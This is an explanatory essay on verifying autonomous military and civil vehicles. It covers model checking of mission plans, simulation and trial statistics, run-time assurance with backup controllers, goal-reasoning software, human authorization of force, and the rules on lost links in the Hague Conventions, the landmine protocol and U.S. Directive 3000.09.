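After they rewrote the first property to allow either speed, it passed. Another of the 14 properties already covered a link failure with no vessel to avoid, and it passed too.

Changing the property was probably right here, since a boat should not hold position in front of a ship. But if a team rewrites a property after every counterexample, the plan will eventually pass and the specification will just describe whatever the software does. The people who will use the vehicle should decide whether surprising behaviour is acceptable, because that decision is part of validation.

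Plain-language versions of properties can differ from the formulas in important ways. Niu and colleagues list the property that the boat always changes to standby or holds position if the link is lost, and this property passed. Yet in the last counterexample in the table, the link was lost and the boat did neither, at least at first. The formula may allow the boat more time than the sentence suggests, but a commander who read only the sentence would not know this.

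The same problem affects orders as simple as "visit points 1, 2 and 3 in that order". Humphrey and colleagues show that a natural translation, "eventually visit 1, after that eventually visit 2, and after that eventually visit 3", also lets a drone visit the points in the order 2, 1, 2, 3. That route could be disastrous if point 2 is safe only after the drone has inspected point 1. The stricter version uses "until" to keep the drone away from point 2 until it has visited point 1, and from point 3 until it has visited point 2.

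Webster and colleagues had to translate rules written for pilots into formulas. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The corresponding formula requires that if the software registers an intruder, it eventually enters an "emergency avoid" phase. The formula includes neither a right turn nor a deadline. They state that they rely on other software to plan and fly the turn correctly. This is a fair way to divide the work, but the proof covers only the decision to avoid the intruder.

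### Faults in the model

Webster and colleagues needed a model with positions and speeds to check a rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others. They modelled an intruder approaching head-on. The aircraft passed 1,129 feet from the intruder in the model, but only 820 feet from it in a detailed flight simulator.

In the model, the aircraft could at first change heading instantly. When Webster and colleagues added a realistic turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the distance fell to 929 feet. They then varied the range at which the aircraft detected the intruder from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the 500-foot rule held every time.

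The error did not change the verdict because the aircraft had enough margin. If the rule had required 1,000 feet, the first model would have passed an aircraft that broke the rule in the simulator.

A detailed model can miss behavior that a simple one covers. With a simple model that represents the intruder alarm as on or off, the checker can test the software's response to both. If no intruder ever comes close in a detailed model, the alarm never goes off and the checker never tests the response to it. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

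Maps can introduce errors too. Humphrey and colleagues represented roads as points up to 1.5 km apart, the distance a drone covers in one minute at 90 km/h, and treated a restricted zone as the set of points inside it. A road that crossed the corner of a zone for less than 1.5 km might have no point inside, and the checker would then approve a route through the zone. Planners can prevent this by enlarging every zone in the model by a safe margin.

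### Plans that software writes

A model checker can generate plans as well as check them. Humphrey and colleagues used NuSMV to check the claim that no sequence of moves could meet the mission's requirements. If such a sequence exists, NuSMV returns it as a counterexample, which can serve as the plan. The plan meets every stated requirement by construction, but it may violate one that the operator forgot to state.

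Plans from other software still need checking, because planning programs can't always express complicated restrictions. In *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen* (2024), Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg propose a method that works for both handwritten and automatically generated plans. It converts each plan into a type of diagram that factory engineers use to describe control systems. Each command becomes a step in the diagram, and each vehicle has its own series of steps.

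Software then checks the diagram for several kinds of mistake. Commands may be missing or in the wrong order, as when a vehicle picks up an object and never puts it down. Two vehicles may try to take the same object at once. Two vehicles may also wait for each other to finish, so that neither ever moves again. A commander reading the two vehicles' orders separately could easily miss this last mistake, because each set looks sensible.

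Few planners can write temporal logic, so Schnakenbeck and colleagues suggest a library of ready-made properties for common commands. The library should work well for properties such as "whatever the vehicle picks up, it later puts down", which are the same on every mission. Someone still has to write the properties specific to one mission.

The same checks would work on a plan from a language model if someone first converted it into a finite list of commands and branches, because the checks do not depend on how the plan was produced. But if the model also translated the commander's orders into temporal logic, it could misread an order the same way both times, and the faulty plan would pass. A person should therefore write the temporal logic properties, or at least approve them separately from the plan.

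### Simulation, hardware tests and field trials

A vehicle's complete software, sensors and surroundings are usually too complex for a proof. According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), engineers then have to verify a simplified model or rely on tests. The main kinds of test differ in how much of the real vehicle they include.

| Method | What is real | What it can miss |
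|---|---|---|
| Model checking | The logic of the plan | Anything left out of the model |
| Simulation | Often the control software | Cases that nobody runs, and errors in the simulated physics |
| Hardware test | The onboard computer, sometimes with its sensors and radios | Effects of weather, terrain and real targets |
| Field trial | The whole vehicle and its surroundings | Rare events, and conditions too dangerous to create |

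Simulation can include continuous movement, wind and sensor noise, which are difficult to fit into a finite model. Engineers often run the same mission many times with random variations, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It can miss rare faults. If a fault appears on one mission in 10,000, a thousand simulated missions have about a 10% chance of revealing it. A model checker will find the fault, however rare, if the model contains it and the search finishes.

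Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, compared simulation with model checking for a small drone that searches a laboratory for three objects and carries them to a drop site. Faults and starting positions varied at random. They built a simplified model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The simulated mission times and failure rates agreed with PRISM's calculated limits.

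That agreement suggests that the simplification is sound, but it is weaker evidence of how a real drone would behave. The PRISM model took its figures for individual actions from smaller simulations, so an error in the simulated flight physics could appear in both results, and only measurements from real flights could reveal it.

Hardware tests are particularly useful for finding timing faults. A simulator can hide these faults by pausing while a slow calculation finishes, whereas a real aircraft keeps moving. Engineers can connect the real onboard computer to simulated sensors, then cut the link, delay messages or send false positions without risking a vehicle. Testers still need field trials to learn how the real sensors and radios perform, but each trial takes time and money, so they can run far fewer of them.

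### What 300 successful trials show

As noted earlier, about 300 trials without a failure support only a failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. The figure comes from the chance that a vehicle with a true failure rate of p passes 300 independent trials, which is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a vehicle has probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. A vehicle that failed on one mission in a hundred would therefore still have about a 5% chance of passing every trial. At that failure rate, a force that flew 1,000 missions should expect about ten failures.

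Testers need many more trials to show a lower failure rate. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a road vehicle that must have less than one accident per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without an accident, or more than 340 years for a single vehicle. They add that collecting such data on real roads would mean using an unverified vehicle for a long time. Engineers usually derive separate requirements for the sensors, the controls and other parts, and verify those.

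The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Testers who fly the same route toward the same target 300 times learn little more than they would from a few flights. Unrepresentative trials are more dangerous. Suppose an enemy jams both the link and satellite positioning on 5% of real missions, and the vehicle always fails when both are jammed. On a test range without jamming, it could complete all 300 trials, although its true failure rate is 5%. If the trials had included jamming as often as real missions do, the chance of 300 successes would have been about two in ten million.

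Proofs and trials are therefore most useful on different parts of the same vehicle. A model checker can show that the drone in the example never releases a weapon unless its software has recorded an authorization and identified a target, but it can't show how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck, which trials with real cameras can estimate. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers can't model what they don't know about, and trials also miss conditions that nobody thought to test. However, engineers can give the vehicle a run-time monitor that checks during the mission whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold.

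## How a machine can respond to conditions its plan did not anticipate

A run-time monitor can detect that an assumption behind a plan no longer holds, but the vehicle still needs a useful response. Its options depend largely on how far its designers anticipated the event.

### Planned, unforeseen and unrepresented events

The table gives three events that an armed drone might meet on its way to a military truck.

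| Kind of event | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The link fails | The drone runs its lost-link procedure |
| Unforeseen instance of a planned class | A new crane, missing from the map, stands in the way | The drone flies around it, as it would around any obstacle |
| Unrepresented event | The truck's crew surrender, and the software has no category for surrender | The drone carries on as if nothing had happened |

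The plan contains no specific response to the crane or the surrender, so both are unanticipated conditions. The crane causes little trouble because the machine can treat it as an obstacle, and flying around works for nearly every kind of obstacle. Testers who have tried this on trees, walls and pylons can reasonably expect it to work on cranes.

Broad classes are dangerous when the response is irreversible. Suppose designers define a hostile ship as any source of strong radio signals like a warship's, and the planned response is to attack. The software will then attack anything that fits the definition, including things the designers did not anticipate.

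Engineers can extend a plan to cover an event it omits by adding a category for that event, but only if someone has thought of the event and the sensors can recognize it.

### Detecting trouble without knowing the cause

An event that the vehicle's plan leaves out may still affect something the vehicle measures. If an underwater vehicle is expected to use 14,400 units of energy on a survey and actually uses 23,284, it has clearly met something its plan did not allow for. The energy reading alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is a strong current, a fishing net around the propeller, a leaking battery or a faulty meter. The vehicle could continue with a larger reserve if the cause is a current, which may ease, but it should probably head home if the cause is a net, which will keep slowing it down.

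Brutzman and colleagues point out that missing even one message can invalidate everything a vehicle does afterwards, and they propose a ledger of all messages to expose gaps. A vehicle that has received orders 14 and 16 can detect that it missed order 15, but it cannot determine whether that order changed its route or withdrew its permission to attack. A cautious rule would let the vehicle keep navigating but suspend weapon release until the missing order arrived. But an enemy could then disarm the vehicle by blocking a single message.

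A fault can also corrupt the data that would reveal it. Usach, Vila and colleagues (2018), in *Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, distinguish faults from the dangerous situations they lead to. In one of their examples, a satellite-positioning fault makes an aircraft's position inaccurate, and the aircraft crosses the boundary of its permitted area. Software that checks the boundary using the same faulty position may never detect the crossing. Comparing that position with data from inertial sensors or a camera can reveal a disagreement, but with only two sources the software can't determine which one is wrong.

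A monitor compares measurements with expectations, so it cannot detect an event that leaves every measurement as expected. When the crew of a targeted truck surrenders, for example, the truck keeps its shape and position, the drone's fuel level matches the forecast, and the operator's authorization is still on record.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers do not have to identify every cause of trouble if they can limit the consequences. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the vehicle and the commands of its main controller, which may be too complex to verify. If those commands are about to take the vehicle past a safety limit, a simpler, verified backup controller takes over. The method works with any main controller, including a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an incident over Arizona.

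In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could respond correctly without identifying what was wrong with the pilot, because the same manoeuvre would have been right if he had been disoriented or looking at a map.

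Many of these systems pair the two controllers in a design called the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 airliner as an example. Its complex main controller optimizes the flight, and a second controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. A different design matters because copies of the main controller would share its mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to such faults, which are common in software that learns from data.

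The backup has to take over while it can still help. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, but it can no longer stop. For a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a, the highest safe speed at distance d from an obstacle is

v = √(2ad).

A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² and is 40 m from a wall can stop in time if it is travelling at up to 20 m/s. Above that speed, a collision is already inevitable.

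Most aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their backup manoeuvre has to end in something they can keep doing, such as flying in a circle clear of obstacles. Software can simulate this manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight and hand over control while the simulated path still ends safely. The simulation should include the remaining fuel.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching rule as the key design challenge. The study's rule assumes that an opposing vehicle will hold its speed and direction for a short time. That assumption is sensible on a racetrack or a road, but an enemy who knew about it could deliberately change speed or direction.

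*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller beforehand by checking its safety during operation. This allows engineers to use neural networks as controllers. In one case study, such controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the architecture still prevented collisions. Engineers must verify the checking software and its model of the aircraft instead of the backup controller.

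Every version depends on such a model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. This is particularly likely for military vehicles because they may be damaged. An aircraft with a damaged wing, for example, may be unable to make the turn that its backup controller relies on.

### Switching before a boundary

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying straight toward the edge of its permitted area at 30 m/s. The monitor checks its position every second, the aircraft needs 150 m to turn, and its estimated position may be wrong by 50 m. The backup must take over when the estimated distance to the boundary falls to

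30 × 1 + 150 + 50 = 230 m.

The first term covers the distance flown between checks. If the estimate is 231 m at one check, the main controller stays in charge, and the estimate falls to 201 m a second later. The aircraft may then actually be only 151 m from the boundary, which leaves just enough room to turn.

Civil drone operators make similar calculations. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, adds up position errors, reaction distance and manoeuvring distance. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area* lists turn radius as a detail that may partly determine the margin for a fixed-wing aircraft. That radius is

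r = v² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 30 m/s, a bank of about 31 degrees gives the 150 m in the example. Doubling the speed at the same bank would quadruple the radius to 600 m and raise the switching distance to 710 m.

If the position error grows to 200 m, the switching distance becomes 30 + 150 + 200 = 380 m. The monitor can use this distance only if the software detects that the error has grown. If the software still uses an error of 50 m, the backup may not take over until the estimated distance to the boundary is 201 m, when the aircraft could be 1 m away. The aircraft would then overshoot the boundary by 149 m, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

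When an aircraft loses satellite positioning, the error in its position estimate keeps growing. With the inertial sensor described earlier, whose acceleration readings are off by 0.01 m/s², the error reaches 200 m after 200 seconds. In a corridor 2 km wide, the margins on the two sides would meet in the middle after less than seven minutes, and the monitor could no longer show that the aircraft was safe anywhere in the corridor. A good design would send the aircraft home well before that, while its position estimate was still accurate enough for the trip. An enemy could therefore turn the aircraft back by jamming satellite positioning.

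A monitor can also block weapon release outside an approved area or when the software has no authorization on record. The backup is then simple, because withholding a weapon still on its rack takes no manoeuvring. Stopping a weapon that has started its attack is harder. A drone diving at 30 m/s that needs 150 m to pull out cannot break off in the last five seconds of its dive.

### Four responses to one surprise

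A backup controller can keep a vehicle within its limits, but the vehicle must still finish or abandon its mission. The underwater vehicle in the earlier example used 62% more energy than expected on its first survey and has other areas to visit. It could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the vehicle would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all exit | Follow one instruction meant for every unlisted problem | The instruction may not suit this problem |
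| Asking a person | Surface, report the energy use and wait for orders | It needs a link and a person with time to answer |
| Replanning for the same goal | Look for a shorter route through all the areas | There may be no route short enough |
| Changing the goal | Drop the least valuable area | Someone must have decided what each area is worth |

The catch-all exit is the easiest response to program because it needs only one extra branch. Changing the goal may be the most useful response, but it gives the software the most freedom to make a bad decision.

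### Catch-all exits and missing links

The Naval Postgraduate School's mission plans include a final state for problems that the planners did not list. In *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), this state carries the instruction "Halt and await further orders". The instruction suits the school's plan for finding a sailor who has fallen overboard, because the drone works close to its ship and the crew can take control of it.

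The same exit appears in missions to track a distant lifeboat and to defend a merchant ship from pirates. If a vehicle takes this exit because its link is broken, it will wait for orders that cannot reach it, and it will have no later instruction to follow because the exit is a final state. The instruction to halt is also a problem for aircraft that cannot hover. Vehicles that are unable to operate take a separate exit and deploy a recovery beacon, which an enemy could follow as easily as a friendly ship could.

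Brutzman and colleagues recognize that long-distance missions need default behaviour set in advance, and several steps in the diagrams have time limits. The catch-all exit also needs a time limit. For example, a boat could wait half an hour for orders and then head for its recovery position.

In the same diagrams, if the planner defines no failure branch for a goal, failure leads by default to the same next step as success. This does little harm when a vehicle is searching for a lifeboat, but in an armed mission a failed identification could lead to the next stage of the attack, just as a successful one would. A safer default would lead to an exit that uses no force wherever a branch is missing.

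### Asking a person to choose

A demonstration in Texas shows how software can help a person respond to an unexpected problem. In December 2025, Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that it had simulated several fuel problems on a Stalker drone in flight. Within seconds, AI software in the ground control system produced alternative plans and showed them to the operator. After the operator chose one, the software gave the Stalker's tasks to a second drone and ordered the Stalker home.

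*Lockheed demos AI battle management system that can improvise* (Montalbano, 2025) reports the test from the company's news release. The testers chose the fuel problems in advance, and low fuel is one of the most common problems that planners prepare for, so the test did not involve the kind of unforeseen event that "improvise" suggests. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that software can quickly move tasks between drones, but weak evidence about how it would handle events it has no way to represent. The company gave no figures on how good the alternative plans were.

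The planning software also ran on the ground, so the drones depended on the link for new orders. Sending a choice from a short list takes little data. Two bits can identify one of four plans, although the message also needs protection against forgery. But the operator also needs a way to reject all the plans if none suits the situation.

Asking the operator can fail even when the link works. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) notes that an operator may have an outdated picture of the drone's surroundings or too much other work to compare the alternatives in time.

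### Replanning and the freedom to change goals

In their study of civil cargo drones, Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish tactical replanning, such as flying around bad weather, from strategic replanning, which changes the goals or their order. In one of their scenarios, a drone has to cross a motorway where an accident has brought in rescue helicopters. It could keep its goal and look for another way to its destination, or give up the delivery and land at an alternative airport.

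Today's drones typically rely on predefined procedures for foreseeable problems. In their review, Nagarajan and colleagues found plenty of research on routes and flight paths but little on how a single drone should decide which goals to give up. They propose that future software generate several plans, compare them and carry out the best one. If two plans achieve every goal, for example, the one with an extra landing site within reach should rank higher.

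The best plan depends on what the drone is for. A drone that serves an offshore wind farm can crash into the sea as a last resort. One that carries aid to a disaster area may have no known safe place to crash, and people may need it for further deliveries. The proposal is sensible, but it mostly identifies a gap, because the team has yet to build the complete system and test it in flight.

In a weapon, replanning for the same goal is dangerous when an unexpected event has removed the reason for the goal. If smoke blocks a drone's way to a truck whose crew have surrendered, a better planner makes the drone more likely to reach them. Changing the goal is also risky, because software that replaces an unreachable truck with a nearby one has selected a target, and the weapon may then no longer count as semi-autonomous under the American definition.

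Allowing only a person to add new targets would avoid much of this danger. The software could still drop or postpone an attack, or switch to a task that does not involve force. The vehicle could adapt freely as long as doing so did not expand its authority to use force.

### Goal reasoning in GRAVITAS

Software that changes its own goals must detect when events differ from what it expected, look for an explanation, form possible new goals and choose among them. Researchers call this goal reasoning. A team that included researchers from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built a system of this kind for an underwater vehicle that spends long periods with little contact (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019, *GRAVITAS*).

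GRAVITAS repeatedly gathers sensor data, updates its model of the vehicle and the surroundings, and tests whether the current plan still meets the requirements. If the plan fails, the system uses a model checker to make a new one.

To compare plans, GRAVITAS puts everything on one scale. Each goal earns a reward, energy and other resources have a cost, and the system looks for the plan with the highest

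total reward − total cost.

The designers scored returning for recovery higher than visiting all the survey positions combined, so the vehicle would normally drop survey work before giving up its return. They could also mark some positions as critical, which the plan had to include whatever the scores, so a vehicle short of energy might visit those positions and fail to return.

Bride and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with three survey areas, worth 22,807, 31,313 and 51,918 points. A random strong current could double the vehicle's energy use. One such current caused the 62% overrun described above, so the software raised its later forecasts to 162% of the original estimates. It calculated that the vehicle could not survey both remaining areas, and it chose the one worth 31,313 points.

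The current then eased. The second survey used 17,411 units, compared with the revised forecast of 27,216, and the software lowered its multiplier to 104%. It had detected the discrepancy correctly but had treated a temporary current as a lasting change, so the vehicle may have given up an area that it had enough energy to survey. Still, it returned safely, and surveying too little is a much less serious mistake than running out of power at sea.

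In another example, the vehicle has to surface to report by satellite, but a hostile ship is nearby. The model checker found that no plan could both send the report and avoid contact. Bride and colleagues then added a task that moved the vehicle away from the ship before it surfaced, and the checker found a plan. GRAVITAS can combine the goals and tasks that its designers give it, which helps with unforeseen variations on the kinds of events they planned for, but it cannot invent a task for an event that its model does not represent.

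Planning time is another limit. The team measured it on the kind of small computer that one of the vehicles carries. The table shows the average time needed to choose the order of the areas and the entry and exit points for each, and how far a vehicle would travel while waiting for the plan.

| Survey areas | Planning time | Underwater vehicle at 1.5 m/s | Aircraft at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 s | 0.2 m | 4 m |
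| 3 | 3.20 s | 5 m | 96 m |
| 4 | 40.26 s | 60 m | 1.2 km |
| 5 | 290.70 s | 436 m | 8.7 km |

Bride and colleagues judged this level of detail feasible only with fewer than three areas. Choosing only the order of five areas took 0.16 s. They also suggest letting a faster but less trustworthy planner propose a plan, then using the model checker's model to test only that plan. This closely resembles run-time assurance, with a complex planner in place of the complex controller.

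Bride and colleagues proved that the planning model never produces a plan in which the vehicle runs out of battery, hits an obstacle or surfaces close to a hostile vessel. These proofs cover the high-level plan, not the software that turns it into rudder movements. They also depend on the accuracy of the model's figures. The first survey used 62% more energy than the model had forecast, so a vehicle with a smaller reserve could have run out of power while following a verified plan. The team tested the missions only in simulation, so the system's ability to cope with real currents and faulty sensors has not been demonstrated at sea.

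### The hospital-ship decoy

The earlier hospital-ship scenario tests these responses against an enemy who deliberately creates unexpected conditions. The attackers slip into a harbour, board a hospital ship and fit its upper decks with devices that imitate the signals of a threatening warship. They then withdraw to a safe distance, switch on the devices and watch.

In the version without safeguards, the robot swarm attacks the hospital ship because the false signals exceed a preset threshold. Brutzman and McGhee mark lethal force as authorized in this version too, so a monitor that checked only for a recorded authorization would allow the attack.

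A catch-all exit would not help either, because each step of the swarm's plan succeeds and the software never reaches the exit. Replanning for the same goal could make matters worse, because if a breakwater blocked the robots, they would look for another route to the hospital ship.

Goal reasoning could help if the software had a list of the ships in the harbour and their berths. Warship signals from a hospital ship's berth would then be a discrepancy, and the robots could stop the attack and start a search. Without the list, the signals match what the software expects from an enemy. A monitor could also use the list to block attacks near the hospital ship. However, the attackers could then plant their devices on a ferry that nobody had thought to protect.

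In the version that requires human confirmation, the robots still move toward the signals and classify their source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. If a person refuses to confirm the counterattack, the defenders alert their other forces and look for intruders. A person can identify the source in ways the swarm cannot, such as calling the hospital ship or looking across the harbour.

This protection depends on when the person decides. Brutzman and colleagues allow human authorization either in real time or in advance. Advance authorization would fail here because the commander would have approved a counterattack before the false signals appeared. A person therefore needs to confirm the identification after the signals appear and before the robots attack. If the attackers also jam the link, the software must treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

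Brutzman and McGhee also claim that these constraints speed up the defence. This is plausible in their scenario, since the defenders start looking for the real attackers sooner. If the apparent source of the signals really were attacking, waiting for confirmation would delay the response. The scenario cannot show how often each case would occur, because its writers decided in advance that the signals were false.

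### Whether to withhold force by default

The case for withholding force is strong when something happens that a weapon's plan does not cover. The software has the least basis for judging events it does not represent, and commanders can often attack later if the weapon holds fire, whereas they cannot undo a wrongful attack. For most attacks on vehicles or buildings, waiting means a lost opportunity.

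Waiting can lead to deaths when people are already under attack. On October 12, 2000, al-Qaeda attackers in Yemen detonated a small boat full of explosives beside the American destroyer USS Cole. Brutzman and colleagues write that the crew's rules of engagement hindered their response to the suspicious boat. The Cole was attacked by a hostile boat that looked harmless, which is the reverse of the hospital-ship scenario, where the danger is firing at something harmless that looks hostile.

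A simple calculation shows how the balance can change. Suppose that firing at an attacking boat would save an average of 16 people, and that firing at a harmless boat would kill 4. If p is the probability that the boat is attacking, firing saves more innocent people than it kills when

16p > 4(1 − p),

which means when p is above 20%.

Suppose one approaching boat in 1,000 is an attacker, and software flags 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless boats. A flagged boat has only about an 8% chance of being an attacker, so the weapon should hold its fire. If the boat then ignores a warning, which attackers are ten times as likely to do as harmless boats, the chance that it is an attacker rises to about 47%. By this estimate, more people would now die if the weapon held its fire than if it shot.

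The result depends on the share of boats that are attackers, which nobody can know well. If only one boat in 10,000 were an attacker, the chance that this boat was one would still be about 8% after it ignored the warning. A person may have recent intelligence about a threat to the harbour, whereas software out of contact has only the estimate that planners loaded before launch. The calculation is therefore a clearer argument for warnings and other ways of gathering information than for automatic fire.

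The school's pirate scenario follows this approach. The robots photograph and classify the boats, and a person confirms the result. Warnings then go out by loudspeaker, light, siren and radio, and the robots watch how the pirates respond. According to the diagram, the warnings may provoke the pirates. The robots may attack only after a person has authorized lethal force, and during the attack they keep checking for new guidance and for signs that the pirates are retreating.

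If the link fails before authorization arrives, a robot that withholds force can still stay with the merchant ship, record the attack and try to call for help, though this may do little to help a crew under fire. A commander who expects such an attack can authorize defence in advance, within a small area, for a short time and only against boats that a person has already identified. People can check these limits, and the software does not have to decide for itself that an emergency justifies an exception.

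An enemy could still learn the limits and attack outside them, or jam the link just before authorization was due. Commanders can reduce this risk by keeping crewed ships or other defences close enough to protect people who need it. They can also use automatic defences against incoming missiles, because missiles behave very differently from almost anything civilian. Automatic fire is much less suitable against small boats in a harbour, where harmless boats approach ships all the time.

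Giving a weapon broad permission to defend people in unforeseen situations would create a larger danger. The software would have to recognize who was attacking whom, and an enemy could stage the evidence, as the attackers do with the hospital ship. Withholding force is therefore the better default for events the plan did not anticipate, even though it will sometimes leave people undefended. Planners also have to choose before launch where a weapon in flight will go when it breaks off.

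## What law and arms control require of weapons out of contact

When governments met at The Hague in 1907, navies were already using weapons that nobody could call back. The treaty they agreed on, and later rules on landmines, set out what must happen once a weapon has left its user's control. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Anews summarizes that law as requiring the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

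### Drifting mines and missed torpedoes

Article I of Hague Convention VIII forbids the use of naval mines that explode on contact, and of torpedoes, unless they become harmless in time.

| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | "One hour at most" after the person who laid it ceases to control it |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
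| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark |

The rule for unanchored mines works like a lost-link timer that disarms the mine. Nobody has to keep control of the mine, but the rule limits how long, and therefore how far, it can drift while armed. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts 1.85 km in an hour.

Anchored mines may stay armed with nobody watching them. Governments must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the government that laid them must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The announcement partly makes up for the missing surveillance because ships can then avoid the area. A similar warning about a drone searching a populated region would help much less, because most residents can't leave.

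The torpedo rule suits a weapon that runs straight, because it has clearly missed once it passes its target. A homing torpedo can turn around and search again, and the convention does not specify whether the torpedo has missed after one pass or only when it runs out of fuel. If it may keep searching until then, it could find a neutral ship, which is the danger the convention was written to reduce.

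These rules have less legal force than their wording suggests. They apply only if every country fighting in a war is a party to the convention. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has therefore never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also notes that the text effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which can react to a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

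### Landmines that stop working

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets numerical limits for landmines but doesn't cover anti-ship mines. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol's strictest standards apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

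If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet these limits, 1,000 will have failed to destroy themselves after 30 days, and 10 will still work after 120 days. If none of the 1,000 self-destructs late, the backup has to disable 99% of them. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. Battery exhaustion is a good backup because it happens even if the self-destruction timer is faulty.

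The limits are also practical to test. By the earlier calculation, showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can place 3,000 mines without explosives on a range for 120 days, which is far easier than sending 3,000 drones against realistic targets.

For anti-personnel mines placed by hand, the protocol allows human monitoring in place of a self-destruction mechanism. The army that places the mines must mark and fence the area, have soldiers monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. If an enemy attack forces the army out, it doesn't have to meet these conditions until it regains the area. Some mines that throw fragments in one direction can go without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays right beside them and keeps civilians out.

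Neither safeguard enables a mine to distinguish civilians from soldiers. A mine that injures a farmer on its third day still meets the reliability standard, though the protocol separately bans indiscriminate use. The protocol requires remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to have self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Most countries have gone further on anti-personnel mines by joining the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits them.

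Some drones might count as mines under the protocol, which defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes because a person or vehicle is present, comes close or touches it. A drone that lands beside a road and detonates when a truck passes arguably fits this definition, but one that circles overhead does not.

### American rules for lost communications

American policy deals with lost contact more directly. U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the source of the definitions used so far, binds the department but is not a treaty, and it excludes mines. If communications were degraded or lost, the 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and engaging by themselves any targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

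A drone with target lock could follow this rule after its link failed, because its operator had already chosen the target. If the drone lost sight of a targeted truck and attacked a similar one instead, it would break the rule.

GlobalSpec, a standards database, lists later versions of the directive from May 2017 and January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense kept the rule on lost communications in a revised copy of the 2012 text but left it out of the 2023 version. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, presents the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since then.

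| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep within them | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing should achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon performs as intended | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
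| Supervised local defence exempt from senior review | Crewed sites and vehicles, but never against people | Adds uncrewed vehicles and vessels; only against materiel |

Dropping the lost-communications rule removed a plain instruction to engineers about what a weapon must not do when its link fails, but otherwise had limited effect. Under the 2012 directive, senior officials could already approve a weapon that fell outside the rule. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon designed to choose its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so in most cases it needs senior approval, once before formal development and again before fielding.

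The 2023 directive also has a stronger rule on limits. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The earlier wording was "seek" rather than "obtain". A jammed weapon can send a request but can't get an answer, so under the new wording it has to end the engagement.

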